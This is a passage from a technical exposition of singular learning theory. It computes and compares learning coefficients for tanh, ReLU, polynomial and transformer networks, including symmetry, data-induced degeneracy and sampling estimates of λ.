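Now let the target be tanh(x), which one unit can produce. Up to sign flips, the network can reproduce it in two ways. Either one unit produces tanh(x) and the other contributes nothing, or both have incoming weight 1 and their outgoing weights add up to 1.

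The first case is an unused unit, with a₁ = b₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, and b₂ different from 0 and ±1. Changing b₂ has no effect. Changing a₁, b₁ and a₂ adds multiples of tanh(x), x·tanh′(x) and tanh(b₂x) to the output. These three functions are linearly independent, so the loss is quadratic in three directions and λ = 3/2.

For two equal units, write b₁ = 1 + β₁ and b₂ = 1 + β₂, and expand the output around tanh(x):

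f(x) − tanh(x) = s·tanh(x) + t·x·tanh′(x) + ½(a₁β₁² + a₂β₂²)·x²·tanh″(x) + …,

where s = a₁ + a₂ − 1 and t = a₁β₁ + a₂β₂. Let δ = β₁ − β₂ be the gap between the incoming weights. The coefficient of the last term can be rewritten with the identity

a₁β₁² + a₂β₂² = (t² + a₁a₂δ²)/(a₁ + a₂).

If neither outgoing weight is zero, the loss near the solution therefore behaves like s² + t² + δ⁴. The fourth parameter, which divides the outgoing weight between the units, is free, so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4.

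Along the quartic direction, the incoming weights move apart while their weighted average stays at 1. The first-order changes in the two units cancel, so the output changes by order δ² and the loss by order δ⁴.

The last target is the zero function. For small incoming weights, the output is

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)·x − ⅓(a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³)·x³ + ….

At b₁ = b₂ = 0, the outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ can take any value. Let ℓ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Along ℓ = 0, the linear parts of the units cancel, but the cubic term remains for generic a₁ and a₂. The loss therefore behaves like ℓ² + b₂⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

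For example, let a₁ = 2, a₂ = 1, b₁ = −0.05 and b₂ = 0.1. At x = 1 each unit contributes about 0.1 in absolute value, but their sum is only −0.00025.

| Target and solution | D/2 | r/2 | λ | Symmetry | Extra flat dimensions | Higher-order flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two distinct units | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh(x), one unit unused | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| tanh(x), two equal units | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
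| Zero, both incoming weights zero | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The two lowest values arise without any crossing in the solution set, because the loss rises more slowly than quadratically in one of the directions leading away from it. The set is a smooth line near a typical pair of equal units and a smooth plane near a typical solution with b₁ = b₂ = 0.

Other branches cross this line and this plane at special points, but λ is no lower there. For example, the line of equal units meets the line of unused units where a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 1. Near that point, the loss behaves like s² + t² + a₂²δ⁴, so λ is again 5/4.

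The change is gradual when data are finite, as with merging minima. If the target's two units have equal outgoing weights and incoming weights 1 + η and 1 − η, the posterior behaves as if λ were 5/4 until n is of order 1/η⁴.

### The exact formula for one input

Aoyagi and Watanabe calculated λ for tanh networks with one input and one output in 2005. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, gives a formula that covers every solution and any number of outputs. The hidden units fall into groups that have the same incoming weight up to sign, and λ is the sum of the groups' contributions. With one output, these are:

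| Units in the group | Incoming weight is zero | Matches a unit of the target | Any other shared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 3/2 | 5/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5/3 | 3/2 |

The table reproduces all four learning coefficients for the two-unit network. Two distinct target units give 1 + 1 = 2, and two equal units give 5/4. An unused unit next to a working one gives 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, and two units with zero incoming weights give 2/3.

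The third column also shows how much each spare unit raises λ when the target is tanh(x). Each one adds two parameters, which would raise λ by 1 in a regular model. Here the second and third units raise it by 1/4 each, and the fourth by 1/6.

For the zero target, λ grows even more slowly than the number of flat dimensions suggests. Every branch of the solution set has codimension H, the number of hidden units, so c/2 = H/2. When H is a perfect square, the formula gives λ = √H/2 at solutions where all incoming weights are zero:

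| Hidden units | D/2 | c/2 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 2 |

With 100 units, extra flat dimensions lower λ by 50 and higher-order flatness by another 45.

### Where the slow growth comes from

We can find these exponents by counting volume. Take four tanh units and the target tanh(x), at the solution where one unit does the work and the other three have zero incoming and outgoing weights. The working unit's two parameters contribute 1 to λ. The spare units add the terms

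(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃)·x, (a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ + a₃b₃³)·x³, (a₁b₁⁵ + a₂b₂⁵ + a₃b₃⁵)·x⁵, …

to the output, up to constant factors. All of these coefficients must be within about √ε of zero.

1. Restrict the three incoming weights to a size of at most ρ = ε^(1/(2q)), for some number q. This costs a factor of ρ³ in volume and adds 3/(2q) to the exponent.
2. The coefficient of x^j is now at most of order ρ^j. If j is at least q, it is already small enough.
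3. If j is less than q, the outgoing weights must nearly cancel, to within √ε/ρ^j. This adds (1 − j/q)/2 to the exponent.

For q = 3, the incoming weights contribute 1/2 to the exponent, the linear coefficient contributes 1/3, and the rest contribute nothing. The working unit adds 1, so the exponent is 1 + 5/6 = 11/6. For q = 1, 2, 4 and 5, the exponents are 5/2, 2, 15/8 and 19/10. The smallest exponent corresponds to the largest volume, so q = 3 is the best choice.

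*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) works through the same example and obtains the same five numbers by repeated substitution. In the coordinates that determine the result, the loss contains the factor b₁⁶ and the volume element contains b₁¹⁰, so the ratio is (10 + 1)/6 = 11/6. Aoyagi's table gives the same value, 1 + 5/6. The solution with four equal units has a lower λ, 5/3.

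### A bound for any number of inputs and outputs

Kurumadani's main theorem extends the calculation to networks with N inputs, M outputs and one hidden layer without biases. It applies to solutions where the spare units have zero incoming and outgoing weights, and it covers any analytic activation function that is zero at zero and is not a polynomial. (Polynomial activations are covered if the target is zero.)

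Kurumadani explains the formula as a shopping rule. The items for sale are the coefficients in the Taylor expansion of the output, one for each combination of an output and a monomial in the inputs. The price of an item is the degree of its monomial, and only degrees at which the activation function has a nonzero derivative at zero are available. With h spare units, the budget is Nh, the number of their incoming weights. The customer wants at most Mh items, the number of their outgoing weights, and buys the cheapest ones first. Fractions of an item are allowed. Then

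λ ≤ (r + number of items bought)/2,

where r is the Hessian rank at the solution.

In the four-unit example, the capacity is 3 and tanh provides one item of each size 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first item and two-thirds of the second fill this capacity, for a total of 5/3 items, so λ ≤ (2 + 5/3)/2 = 11/6.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The spare units have no effect when their outgoing weights are zero.
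- For at least one choice of incoming weights, the coefficients on the shopping list respond independently to changes in the outgoing weights.
- The functions of the data that multiply these coefficients are linearly independent of each other and of the first-order effects of the working units.
- All other terms in the log-likelihood ratio are built from products of at least two coefficients.

For the networks just described, only the third condition depends on the data. Kurumadani proves that it holds if the inputs have positive density around the origin and the target's units have nonzero incoming weights that differ from each other even after sign flips. A bias acts like an input that always equals 1, so networks with biases do not meet the density requirement and need a separate check.

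If the second condition holds for every nonzero choice of incoming weights, the bound is exact. In the four-unit example, the condition fails when a spare unit's incoming weight is zero or when two spare units' incoming weights are equal up to sign. The theorem alone therefore gives only an upper bound in this example, though Aoyagi's formula confirms that the bound is exact.

For networks with one input, Kurumadani also analyzes spare units that copy the incoming weight of a working unit and have zero outgoing weights. With one output, the item sizes become 2, 3, 4 and so on. The item of size 1 disappears because the working unit can compensate for any first-order change. A capacity of 3 now holds only 4/3 items, which gives the 5/3 found above.

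Copying is not always better, because the later values rise more slowly for copies than for tanh units at zero. With one input and one output, copies give the smaller bound for up to eight spare tanh units. The bounds are equal at nine, and units with zero weights give the smaller bound from ten onwards.

### Several inputs

Flatness matters less when units have many incoming weights. A second input already removes it from the two-unit network with one output and a zero target. In *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection*, Aoyagi (2019) gives exact values for up to four hidden units. For two tanh units with zero weights and a zero target, they simplify to

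λ = min{N, M, (2N + M − 1)/3}.

Half the codimension is the smaller of N and M. The third expression is smaller than both N and M only when N = M, and it then equals N − 1/3. So higher-order flatness lowers λ only when the network has as many inputs as outputs, and the reduction is 1/3.

With two inputs and one output, for example, λ = c/2 = 1. The two incoming weight vectors usually point in different directions, so the linear parts of the units cannot cancel unless the outgoing weights are close to zero.

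These exact values also show where Kurumadani's bound is too high. With two inputs, two outputs and two tanh units, the budget allows four items and the bound is 2, but λ = 5/3. The extra volume lies where the two incoming vectors are nearly parallel. There the linear parts can cancel, and the theorem's second condition fails.

The gap can be larger in linear networks. If the input, hidden and output layers all have width d and the target is zero, Kurumadani's bound is d²/2, while λ is 3d²/8 for even d. At width 4, the bound is 8 and λ is 6.

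For a network with ten inputs, one output and a zero target, the expansion in the inputs has 10 monomials of degree 1, 220 of degree 3 and 2,002 of degree 5. A network with 100 tanh units has 1,000 input weights, while the 100 lowest-degree monomials have a total degree of only 280. Because the total degree is less than the number of input weights, the bound is 50, the same as c/2. The bound falls below c/2 only with more than about 157,000 hidden units. It is not always exact, so λ could fall below c/2 with fewer units, but the contrast with one input is still large.

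### How the activation function matters

The activation function sets the prices. If it lacks a Taylor term of some degree, the items of that degree disappear and the customer has to buy more expensive ones. For a zero target, one input and one output, the rule gives these bounds:

| Activation function | Degrees available | Bound with 2 units | Bound with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| eˣ − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 0.75 | 6.82 |
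| Swish, GELU | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 0.75 | 5.23 |
| tanh, sine, arctan | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 0.67 | 5 |
| Identity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squaring | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bound is lower for tanh than for GELU because tanh is odd, so its Taylor series has no terms of even degree. Without those terms, the loss is flatter where the incoming weights are zero.

With a polynomial activation, there are only finitely many coefficients to match. A squaring network with one input and one output can only compute multiples of x², so it has one coefficient to match, and λ is at most 1/2 however many units it has. The other activation functions have infinitely many Taylor terms, and their bounds on λ keep growing with width.

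### ReLU units

ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero, so Kurumadani's theorem does not apply to it. Aoyagi divides the input space into regions in which the same units are on, so the network is linear within each region. For one hidden layer, λ becomes a sum over groups of units, and each group contributes the learning coefficient of a linear network with two weight matrices. Biases count as one more input. Units that are always off contribute nothing to λ.

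A ReLU unit in a group of its own contributes (M + N)/2 to the learning coefficient. It has M + N + 1 parameters, and rescaling makes one of them redundant.

Aoyagi's derivation treats the regions as fixed, but their boundaries move when the weights change. This makes a difference if two units share a boundary that runs through the data. After rescaling, a network with one input and two such units can be written as

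p₁·ReLU(x − t₁) + p₂·ReLU(x − t₂).

When the target is ReLU(x), moving the two boundaries apart by δ while keeping p₁ + p₂ = 1 and p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ = 0 leaves the output exact except between the boundaries. There the error is of order δ over an interval of length δ, so the squared error integrates to order δ³. The two constraints contribute 1/2 each to λ and the cubic direction contributes 1/3, so λ = 4/3. If we place both units in one group, Aoyagi's formula gives 1 because it leaves out the cubic term.

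An analytic loss cannot have a cubic direction like this one. For tanh units, the corresponding direction is quartic and contributes 1/4.

Without biases, this kind of flatness disappears. With one input, every ReLU unit has its boundary at zero, so the network's function is determined by two slopes, one on each side of zero. The global λ is at most 1 for any width of two or more units.

### Polynomial networks and depth

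The examples so far have one hidden layer. In deeper networks with polynomial activations, the loss can be much flatter because each layer raises the earlier weights to a higher power. Graziani finds λ = 1/(2p) for a single hidden unit with activation x^p and a zero target, since the output depends on the p-th power of the incoming weight. In a chain with one unit per layer and L separate weights, the first weight is raised to the power p^(L−1), so λ falls to 1/(2p^(L−1)).

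Repeating weights has a similar effect even in a linear network. A chain of N separate weights has λ = 1/2 at every depth, but if all N weights are the same parameter w, the loss for a zero target is w^(2N) and λ = 1/(2N).

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* combines both effects. The network has two inputs and applies the same 2×2 weight matrix in all L layers, with the activation x^p in between. The matrix depends on two parameters: its entries are θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁² in the first row, and θ₁² and θ₂² in the second. The target is zero. For squaring activations, the exact algorithm and a standard sampling method give these values at the origin:

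| Layers | Exact λ | Sampling estimate | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

All the computed values, including those for cubic and fourth-power activations, fit the formula

λ = 3(p − 1)/(4(p^L − 1)).

The formula follows from how the output scales. With one layer, the loss behaves like (θ₁ + θ₂)² + θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴, which has one quadratic and one quartic direction, so λ = 3/4. With L layers, multiplying the matrix by a factor u multiplies the output by u to the power 1 + p + … + p^(L−1), and the output does not vanish to this order in any direction from which the matrix can approach zero. The loss is therefore comparable to the one-layer loss raised to that power. Raising a loss to a power divides λ by the power, which gives the formula.

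The network has two parameters at every depth, so D/2 = 1. The origin is an isolated solution because, near it, the output is zero only if the matrix is zero. Since c = 2 and there is no continuous symmetry, the whole reduction comes from higher-order flatness. For five layers of squaring, the reduction is 121/124 of D/2.

The sampling estimates are too low at every depth, and the relative error grows as the loss becomes flatter. They all use the same sampler settings. Such estimates are sensitive to their settings, so tuning these might reduce the error.

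## Redundancy that comes from the data

A network can also have free parameters because of its inputs. If two pixels have the same value in every image, for example, shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change any output, whatever the network's architecture or target.

### Inputs that leave parameters without effect

In the simplest case, linear regression, the model predicts w·x from an input x with D entries, and the true value is w*·x plus noise. The excess loss is proportional to the average of ((w − w*)·x)². If the inputs span only q dimensions, we can choose coordinates in which the last D − q entries of x are always zero. The weights on those entries have no effect, and the loss rises quadratically in the other q directions. So λ = q/2, however large D is. A regression on 1,000 variables that are all linear combinations of the same 20 measurements has λ = 10.

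All of a ReLU unit's parameters can be redundant in this way. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a unit computes a·ReLU(wx + b) with w = 1 and b = −2. The unit is active only when x > 2, so it outputs zero on every input. Small changes to a, w and b don't change this, so all three are free and the unit contributes nothing to λ. If the inputs covered the whole line, only the usual rescaling would be free, and the unit would contribute 1.

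With b = 2 instead, the unit is on for every input, and its output is the straight line awx + ab. The network's output bias can already produce any constant, so the unit adds only an adjustable slope, which raises λ by 1/2.

A tanh unit never switches off completely. Because tanh is analytic, a parameter change that has no first-order effect on an interval of inputs has none anywhere. Narrowing the range of inputs therefore leaves λ unchanged, as long as they still fill an interval. But a parameter's effect can become extremely small. For inputs between −1 and 1, moving the threshold of the unit tanh(x − 10) by 0.1 changes the output by less than 10⁻⁸, yet the unit still contributes the full 3/2 to λ.

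### Dependent activations and gradients

Data can also make parameters redundant in hidden layers, whose inputs are the previous layer's activations. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) identifies three mechanisms: linearly dependent activations, linearly dependent gradients, and ReLU units that fire on the same inputs.

Take a weight matrix W that connects N activations, including a constant 1 for the biases, to the M units of the next layer. Let h(x) be the vector of activations for input x. Adding a matrix A to W changes the preactivations of the next layer (the sums that enter its activation function) by A·h(x). To first order, it changes the network's outputs by

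G(x)·A·h(x),

where G(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those preactivations.

Suppose the activations span only α of the N dimensions over all the inputs. Each of the M rows of W can then move in N − α directions without changing any preactivation. This frees M(N − α) parameters, so each linear dependence among the activations frees M parameters, one for each unit in the next layer. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) proves that these changes can be of any size, work for any activation function, and can be combined freely across layers.

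If the gradients, which are the rows of G(x), span only β of the M dimensions, a change that moves the preactivations in one of the other M − β directions has no first-order effect on the outputs. At an exact fit, this gives N(M − β) zero Hessian eigenvalues. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that higher-order terms can still raise the loss along these directions.

The network with two equal tanh units from the previous section has one dependence of each kind. Both units have incoming weight 1, so their activations are equal for every input. The next layer has one unit, so one parameter is free, namely the division of the outgoing weight between the two units. The gradients, a₁·tanh′(x) and a₂·tanh′(x), are proportional to each other, which gives a second zero eigenvalue. This eigenvalue belongs to the quartic direction, which still contributes 1/4 to λ.

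### Units and heads that act as one block

Bushnaq and colleagues call two ReLU units synchronized if they are on for exactly the same inputs. A block of s synchronized units is linear on those inputs and zero on all others. Its incoming and outgoing weights therefore act as a product of two matrices, and we can insert an invertible s×s matrix and its inverse between them, as in attention. If no preactivation is zero on a finite data set, a matrix close enough to the identity keeps every unit on for the same inputs in that set.

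A block of s synchronized units has s² free dimensions when its incoming and outgoing matrices both have rank s. Rescaling the units one at a time already accounts for s of these dimensions, so synchronization lowers λ by a further s(s − 1)/2. For example, four units, each with 10 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, have 80 weights in total. They contribute (80 − 4)/2 = 38 to λ if their firing patterns all differ and the inputs are varied enough, but (80 − 16)/2 = 32 if they are synchronized.

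Counting the degrees of freedom in what the block can compute gives the same answer. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) uses a condition on matrix rank to describe the outputs of a network whose units share one firing pattern. The block here computes a 10×10 matrix of rank 4, and such matrices have 4·(10 + 10) − 4² = 64 degrees of freedom.

Attention heads can also synchronize, meaning that they have the same attention pattern on every input. When two heads of width k do this, their value and output matrices act like those of a single head of width 2k. If the combined matrices have full rank, the value–output symmetry then has 4k² dimensions instead of 2k², and λ falls by a further k², which is 4,096 for heads of width 64.

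### Counting each direction once

These mechanisms overlap, so adding their separate totals can overstate the redundancy. A layer with four incoming activations and three units has 12 weights. If the activations span three dimensions and the gradients span two, the dependent activations account for 3 redundant directions and the dependent gradients for 4. One direction belongs to both groups, so the total is 6 instead of 7.

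Lanzillotta and Hofmann give a formula without this overlap. The number of independent changes to one layer that have no first-order effect on the outputs is

M(N − α) + α(M − β) + δ, with δ = αβ − rank J,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs with respect to the layer's weights. The last term, δ, covers combinations of activations and gradients that never occur on the same input.

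A network with two inputs and two ReLU units shows how δ arises. In every data point, one input is positive and the other is zero. The first unit has incoming weights (1, −1) and the second has (−1, 1), so each responds to only one kind of data point. The activations and the gradients each span two dimensions, so the first two terms of the formula are zero. But the two weights of −1 only keep a unit off, so small changes to them have no effect. J therefore has rank 2, and δ = 4 − 2 = 2.

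In trained networks, δ can be the largest term. Lanzillotta and Hofmann trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST handwritten digits and measured them on 10,000 images. Once the networks fitted the training data closely, between 16% and 64% of the directions in the second and third layers had no first-order effect. Dependent activations accounted for at most 7% of all directions in either layer. In the second layer, δ made up 76–91% of the directions with no first-order effect, and nearly all of it came from units that fire on only some of the images. Bushnaq and colleagues do not include this source among their three mechanisms, which they present as a starting point rather than a complete account.

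The count for synchronized blocks also needs a correction when the activations entering a block are linearly dependent, because some of the block's s² dimensions may already be in the count. When the outgoing weights have rank s, the correct number of new dimensions is s times the dimension of the space spanned by the block's preactivations. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest the square of that dimension, which is too low. For example, if two synchronized units have proportional preactivations, their rule gives one new dimension, but we can still rescale each unit separately, which gives two.

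Suppose the four units in the 80-weight block are on for every input, and the inputs span only two of the ten dimensions. The free directions are then:

- 4 × 8 = 32 from dependence among the inputs,
- 10 × 2 = 20 from dependence among the four units' activations, which span two dimensions,
- 4 × 2 = 8 from transformations of the block that the first two counts do not include.

This leaves 80 − 60 = 20 directions that matter, so λ = 10. This matches the 20 independent entries of the 10×2 matrix that the block now computes. Adding the full 16 dimensions of the block instead of 8 would give λ = 6, and adding 2² = 4 would give λ = 12.

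Free directions in different layers may also be incompatible. For example, a network that outputs abx with a = b = 0 still computes the zero function if only one weight changes, but not if both do. For MNIST networks trained on only 1,000 images, Lanzillotta and Hofmann counted 13,034 directions layer by layer. When they required every combination to leave the outputs unchanged with the firing patterns held fixed, they could keep 6,719 starting from the first layer or 7,999 starting from the last. In networks of width 64 trained on all 60,000 images, the directions from all layers were compatible.

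### Directions that are almost free

Measured activations are almost never exactly dependent. Suppose that in one direction the inputs to a linear regression have a mean square of only 10⁻⁶. The corresponding weight still adds the full 1/2 to λ, because λ describes the limit of zero tolerance. But moving that weight by up to 1 from its best value raises the loss by at most 10⁻⁶. With far fewer than a million examples, the posterior is almost the same as if the weight had no effect on the loss.

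To describe such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues define the learning coefficient at a tolerance ε,

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε.

λ(ε) is the slope of log V against log ε, and it approaches λ as ε goes to zero. In the regression example, the weakly visible weight adds almost nothing to λ(ε) when ε is well above 10⁻⁶, and about 1/2 when ε is well below it.

Their own example is the loss

L = c²w² + w⁴,

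where c is a small constant and not a codimension. The two terms are equal at |w| = c, where each is c⁴. If ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term decides where the near-optimal region ends. Its length is about 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is about 1/4. If ε is much smaller than c⁴, the quadratic term decides, the length is about 2√ε/c, and λ(ε) is about 1/2. (Bushnaq and colleagues print the crossover as c^(1/4) and the second length as 2√ε/c². Both are misprints.)

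We can also find λ(ε) exactly. If the near-optimal region runs from −w to w, then V = 2w and L(w) = ε, so

λ(ε) = L(w)/(w·L′(w)) = (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²).

For c = 0.1, the crossover is near ε = 10⁻⁴. The coefficient is 0.26 at ε = 10⁻², 0.33 at 2·10⁻⁴ and 0.495 at 10⁻⁶.

The same reasoning gives a rule for hidden layers. If the root mean square of the activations in some direction is below √ε, changing weights of ordinary size on that direction by their own size raises the loss by about ε or less. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat the direction as absent, which removes one effective parameter for each unit in the next layer. Synchronization can also be approximate, when two units differ on only a few inputs.

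How much approximate degeneracy matters depends on the activation function. Lanzillotta and Hofmann detected no exact free directions in GELU networks, but with a looser threshold they found about as many as in ReLU networks. The two activation functions may therefore produce similar redundancy in practice, even though they look very different at zero tolerance.

λ(ε) has some disadvantages. Unlike λ, it can depend on the coordinates and on how far we let the weights move. It also requires a choice of ε, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe as an open problem. They suggest choosing it for the question at hand, for instance by matching the variation between training runs that start from different random seeds.

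They apply λ(ε) to the behavioral loss, their term for the mean squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the trained network on the training inputs. This loss is zero at the trained parameters by construction, so those parameters need not be a minimum of the original loss. It also distinguishes networks that compute different functions but have the same training loss. They call twice the coefficient of this loss at tolerance ε the *effective parameter count*. For similar reasons, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures volume with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the loss.

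Bushnaq and colleagues state that the learning coefficient of the behavioral loss is at least as large as that of the training loss. This can be false if the network does not fit its target exactly. In the earlier example with output w²x and target −θ²x, the training loss has λ = 1/2 at its minimum w = 0, but the behavioral loss there is proportional to w⁴ and has λ = 1/4.

The sample size n can serve as the tolerance. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) defines an effective dimension as n² times the second derivative of log Z(n) with respect to n, where Z is the probability of the data under the model. If Z shrinks like n^(−λ), the effective dimension equals λ. For the loss c²w² + w⁴, the effective dimension rises from about 1/4 to 1/2 as n passes roughly 1/c⁴.

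Chen and colleagues estimate the learning coefficient λ in real networks from the rate at which test loss falls as they add training data. The estimate typically starts low, rises steeply over some range of sample sizes and then levels off. For a network with 78,902 weights trained on MNIST, they obtained 609 ± 560. This is too imprecise to test a formula for λ, but it is far below half the number of weights.

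### Training loss and population loss

λ describes the population loss. On a finite sample, the training loss can be much flatter.

At an exact fit, the Hessian of the training loss depends only on the first derivatives of the model's outputs on the training examples. Its rank is therefore at most the number of examples times the number of outputs per example. The remaining eigenvalues are zero, even if the population loss rises along their eigenvectors.

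For example, the tanh network with 1,201 parameters and one output has λ = 600.5 when the target needs all of its units. If the training set has 500 noiseless examples, the Hessian of the training loss has rank at most 500, which leaves at least 701 zero eigenvalues. If the rank is exactly 500, small parameter changes can adjust all 500 fitted outputs independently. By the constant rank theorem, the parameters can then move along a 701-dimensional surface near the solution without changing the training loss, which has exponent 250. Another 701 suitable examples would raise the rank to 1,201 and the exponent to 600.5.

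The free energy formula uses 600.5 in both cases, but it applies only when n is large. With 500 examples, the posterior still spreads along directions that the data do not constrain. Estimates of λ from sampling the training loss can be too low for the same reason, as probably happened with the adapters fine-tuned on 512 sentence pairs.

The difference disappears if the training set contains every possible input. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) trained tanh networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on addition modulo p. There are p² possible inputs, and for each one the network assigns probabilities to p possible answers. These probabilities sum to one, so each input has p − 1 independent outputs. The total number of independent outputs is 100 for p = 5, 294 for p = 7 and 1,210 for p = 11, and the measured ranks matched these totals exactly. At an exact fit, λ is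 half the rank, which gives 50, 147 and 605.

Lžičař found the same ranks in randomly initialized networks for p = 5 and 7, so training did not create this degeneracy. The ranks also depend on the architecture. A second network could use only the difference between a candidate answer and the sum of the two inputs, so it had to apply one rule to every question. It learned the same task, but its ranks were 4, 6 and 10.

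When the possible inputs are unlimited, more examples do not always raise the rank. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that, for most parameters, n₀ + 1 suitably placed points in one linear region are enough to reach the highest rank that region can give, where n₀ is the number of inputs. After that, only points in other regions can raise the rank. New examples can also break up a synchronized block. For instance, two units that switch on at x = 0.4 and x = 0.5 have the same firing pattern until an example falls between those values.

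Comparing ranks on different sets of inputs can show where the degeneracy comes from. In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) trained networks with three equally wide hidden layers on 6,000 MNIST images. They computed the rank for each network on those images, on 20,000 test images and on random Gaussian inputs.

The rank on the random inputs was almost always close to the maximum that rescaling allows. With the same weights, the rank was lower on the MNIST images, so the additional redundancy came from the images, not the architecture. Adding strong noise to the images before training brought the rank on the training images close to the maximum.

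For layers of up to 25 units, the training and test images gave nearly equal ranks, which suggests that more images of digits would not have raised the rank. This degeneracy is present in the population loss, so it lowers λ. In wider networks, the rank was higher on the test images than on the smaller training set, so part of the flatness of the training loss came from having too few examples.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann tested their free directions in a similar way. They kept the trained weights fixed and added 10,000 new images to the original 10,000. Between 93.8% and 99.0% of the directions in the hidden layers still had no first-order effect. With pure noise as input, the same was true of an average of 99.9% of the directions in the second layer and 98.9% in the third.

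The noise result does not necessarily conflict with the nearly full ranks that Bona-Pellissier and colleagues found on random inputs, because the two experiments measure different weights. In Bona-Pellissier and colleagues' network of width 30, about 91% of the parameters are first-layer weights on raw pixels, and random inputs vary every pixel. Lanzillotta and Hofmann's noise figures are for deeper layers, whose inputs are activations that the earlier layers have already restricted. The networks also differ in width and training method, so the comparison does not show how much of the remaining difference comes from the kind of noise.

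## How much each kind contributes in trained networks

Continuous symmetry is the only contribution we can calculate from the architecture alone, and it is small in large networks. The other contributions depend on λ itself, which researchers can so far only estimate by sampling.

### The share of symmetry

In a transformer with embedding width d = 768 and head width k = 64, the four matrices of an attention head have 4·768·64 = 196,608 weights. The query–key and value–output symmetries together have 2·64² = 8,192 dimensions, about 4% of the total. GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has these widths and 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Its 144 heads have 1,179,648 symmetry dimensions, just under 1% of its 124 million parameters. These symmetries therefore lower λ by about 0.59 million from D/2 = 62 million.

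The count assumes that all four matrices in every head have rank 64 and that no two heads have the same attention pattern. It also relies on GPT-2's position encoding, which adds a vector to each embedding. With RoPE in every head, the total would fall to 599,040.

GPT-2 also has some smaller exact redundancies. Other parameters can reproduce the effects of its key and value biases. The weights and biases after each LayerNorm can absorb that LayerNorm's gain and bias. Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, one direction of the embedding space has no effect on any matrix that reads from that space. These redundancies add about 167,000 dimensions and bring the total to 1.1%.

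In a standard transformer of width d with h heads per layer, each layer has 4d² attention weights and 8d² feedforward weights. The heads in each layer have 2d²/h symmetry dimensions, which equals 1/(6h) of the weights outside the embeddings, so the share shrinks as models gain heads. Pythia-160M, an open language model, has 12 layers of width 768, with 12 heads per layer. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives it 85.1 million parameters outside the embeddings, so the symmetry dimensions are at most 1.4% of that total. The true figure is lower because Pythia applies RoPE to part of each head, which removes some of the symmetries.

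ReLU units contribute even less, since each has hundreds or thousands of weights and only one rescaling. Two networks that Lau and colleagues trained, a small transformer without feedforward blocks and a classifier of handwritten digits, show the difference:

| Network | Parameters | Symmetry dimensions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention symmetries only | 124.4 million | 1,179,648 | 0.95% |
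| Attention-only transformer, 2 layers of 8 heads | 3,355,016 | 32,768 | 0.98% |
| MNIST classifier, 2 hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units | 1,863,690 | 2,048 | 0.11% |

These are shares of the parameter count. Symmetry's share of the reduction is g/(D − 2λ), which is larger, but not by much unless λ is close to D/2. If λ is at most D/4, symmetry accounts for at most about 2% of the reduction in GPT-2 small.

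For the MNIST classifier, we can bound rescaling's share of the reduction in λ without knowing λ itself. 67 of the 784 pixels are black in all 60,000 training images. The 67·1,024 = 68,608 weights on those pixels have no effect on these images, which lowers λ by 34,304. Rescaling lowers it by 1,024. At an exact solution on these inputs, rescaling therefore accounts for at most 3% of the reduction, and any other degeneracy from the data would make its share smaller.

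### Estimating λ by sampling

The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced measures how much the loss rises when one perturbs the trained parameter w* at random. The perturbed parameters w come from the distribution proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), with β = 1/log n.

The factor β "tempers" the posterior, spreading it over a wider range of losses. The term with γ is a localizer, which keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is

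λ̂ = nβ·(average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)).

We can see why this works by ignoring the localizer and replacing the training loss with the population loss. The integral of exp(−nβK) then shrinks like (nβ)^(−λ), so the average excess loss is about λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives λ.

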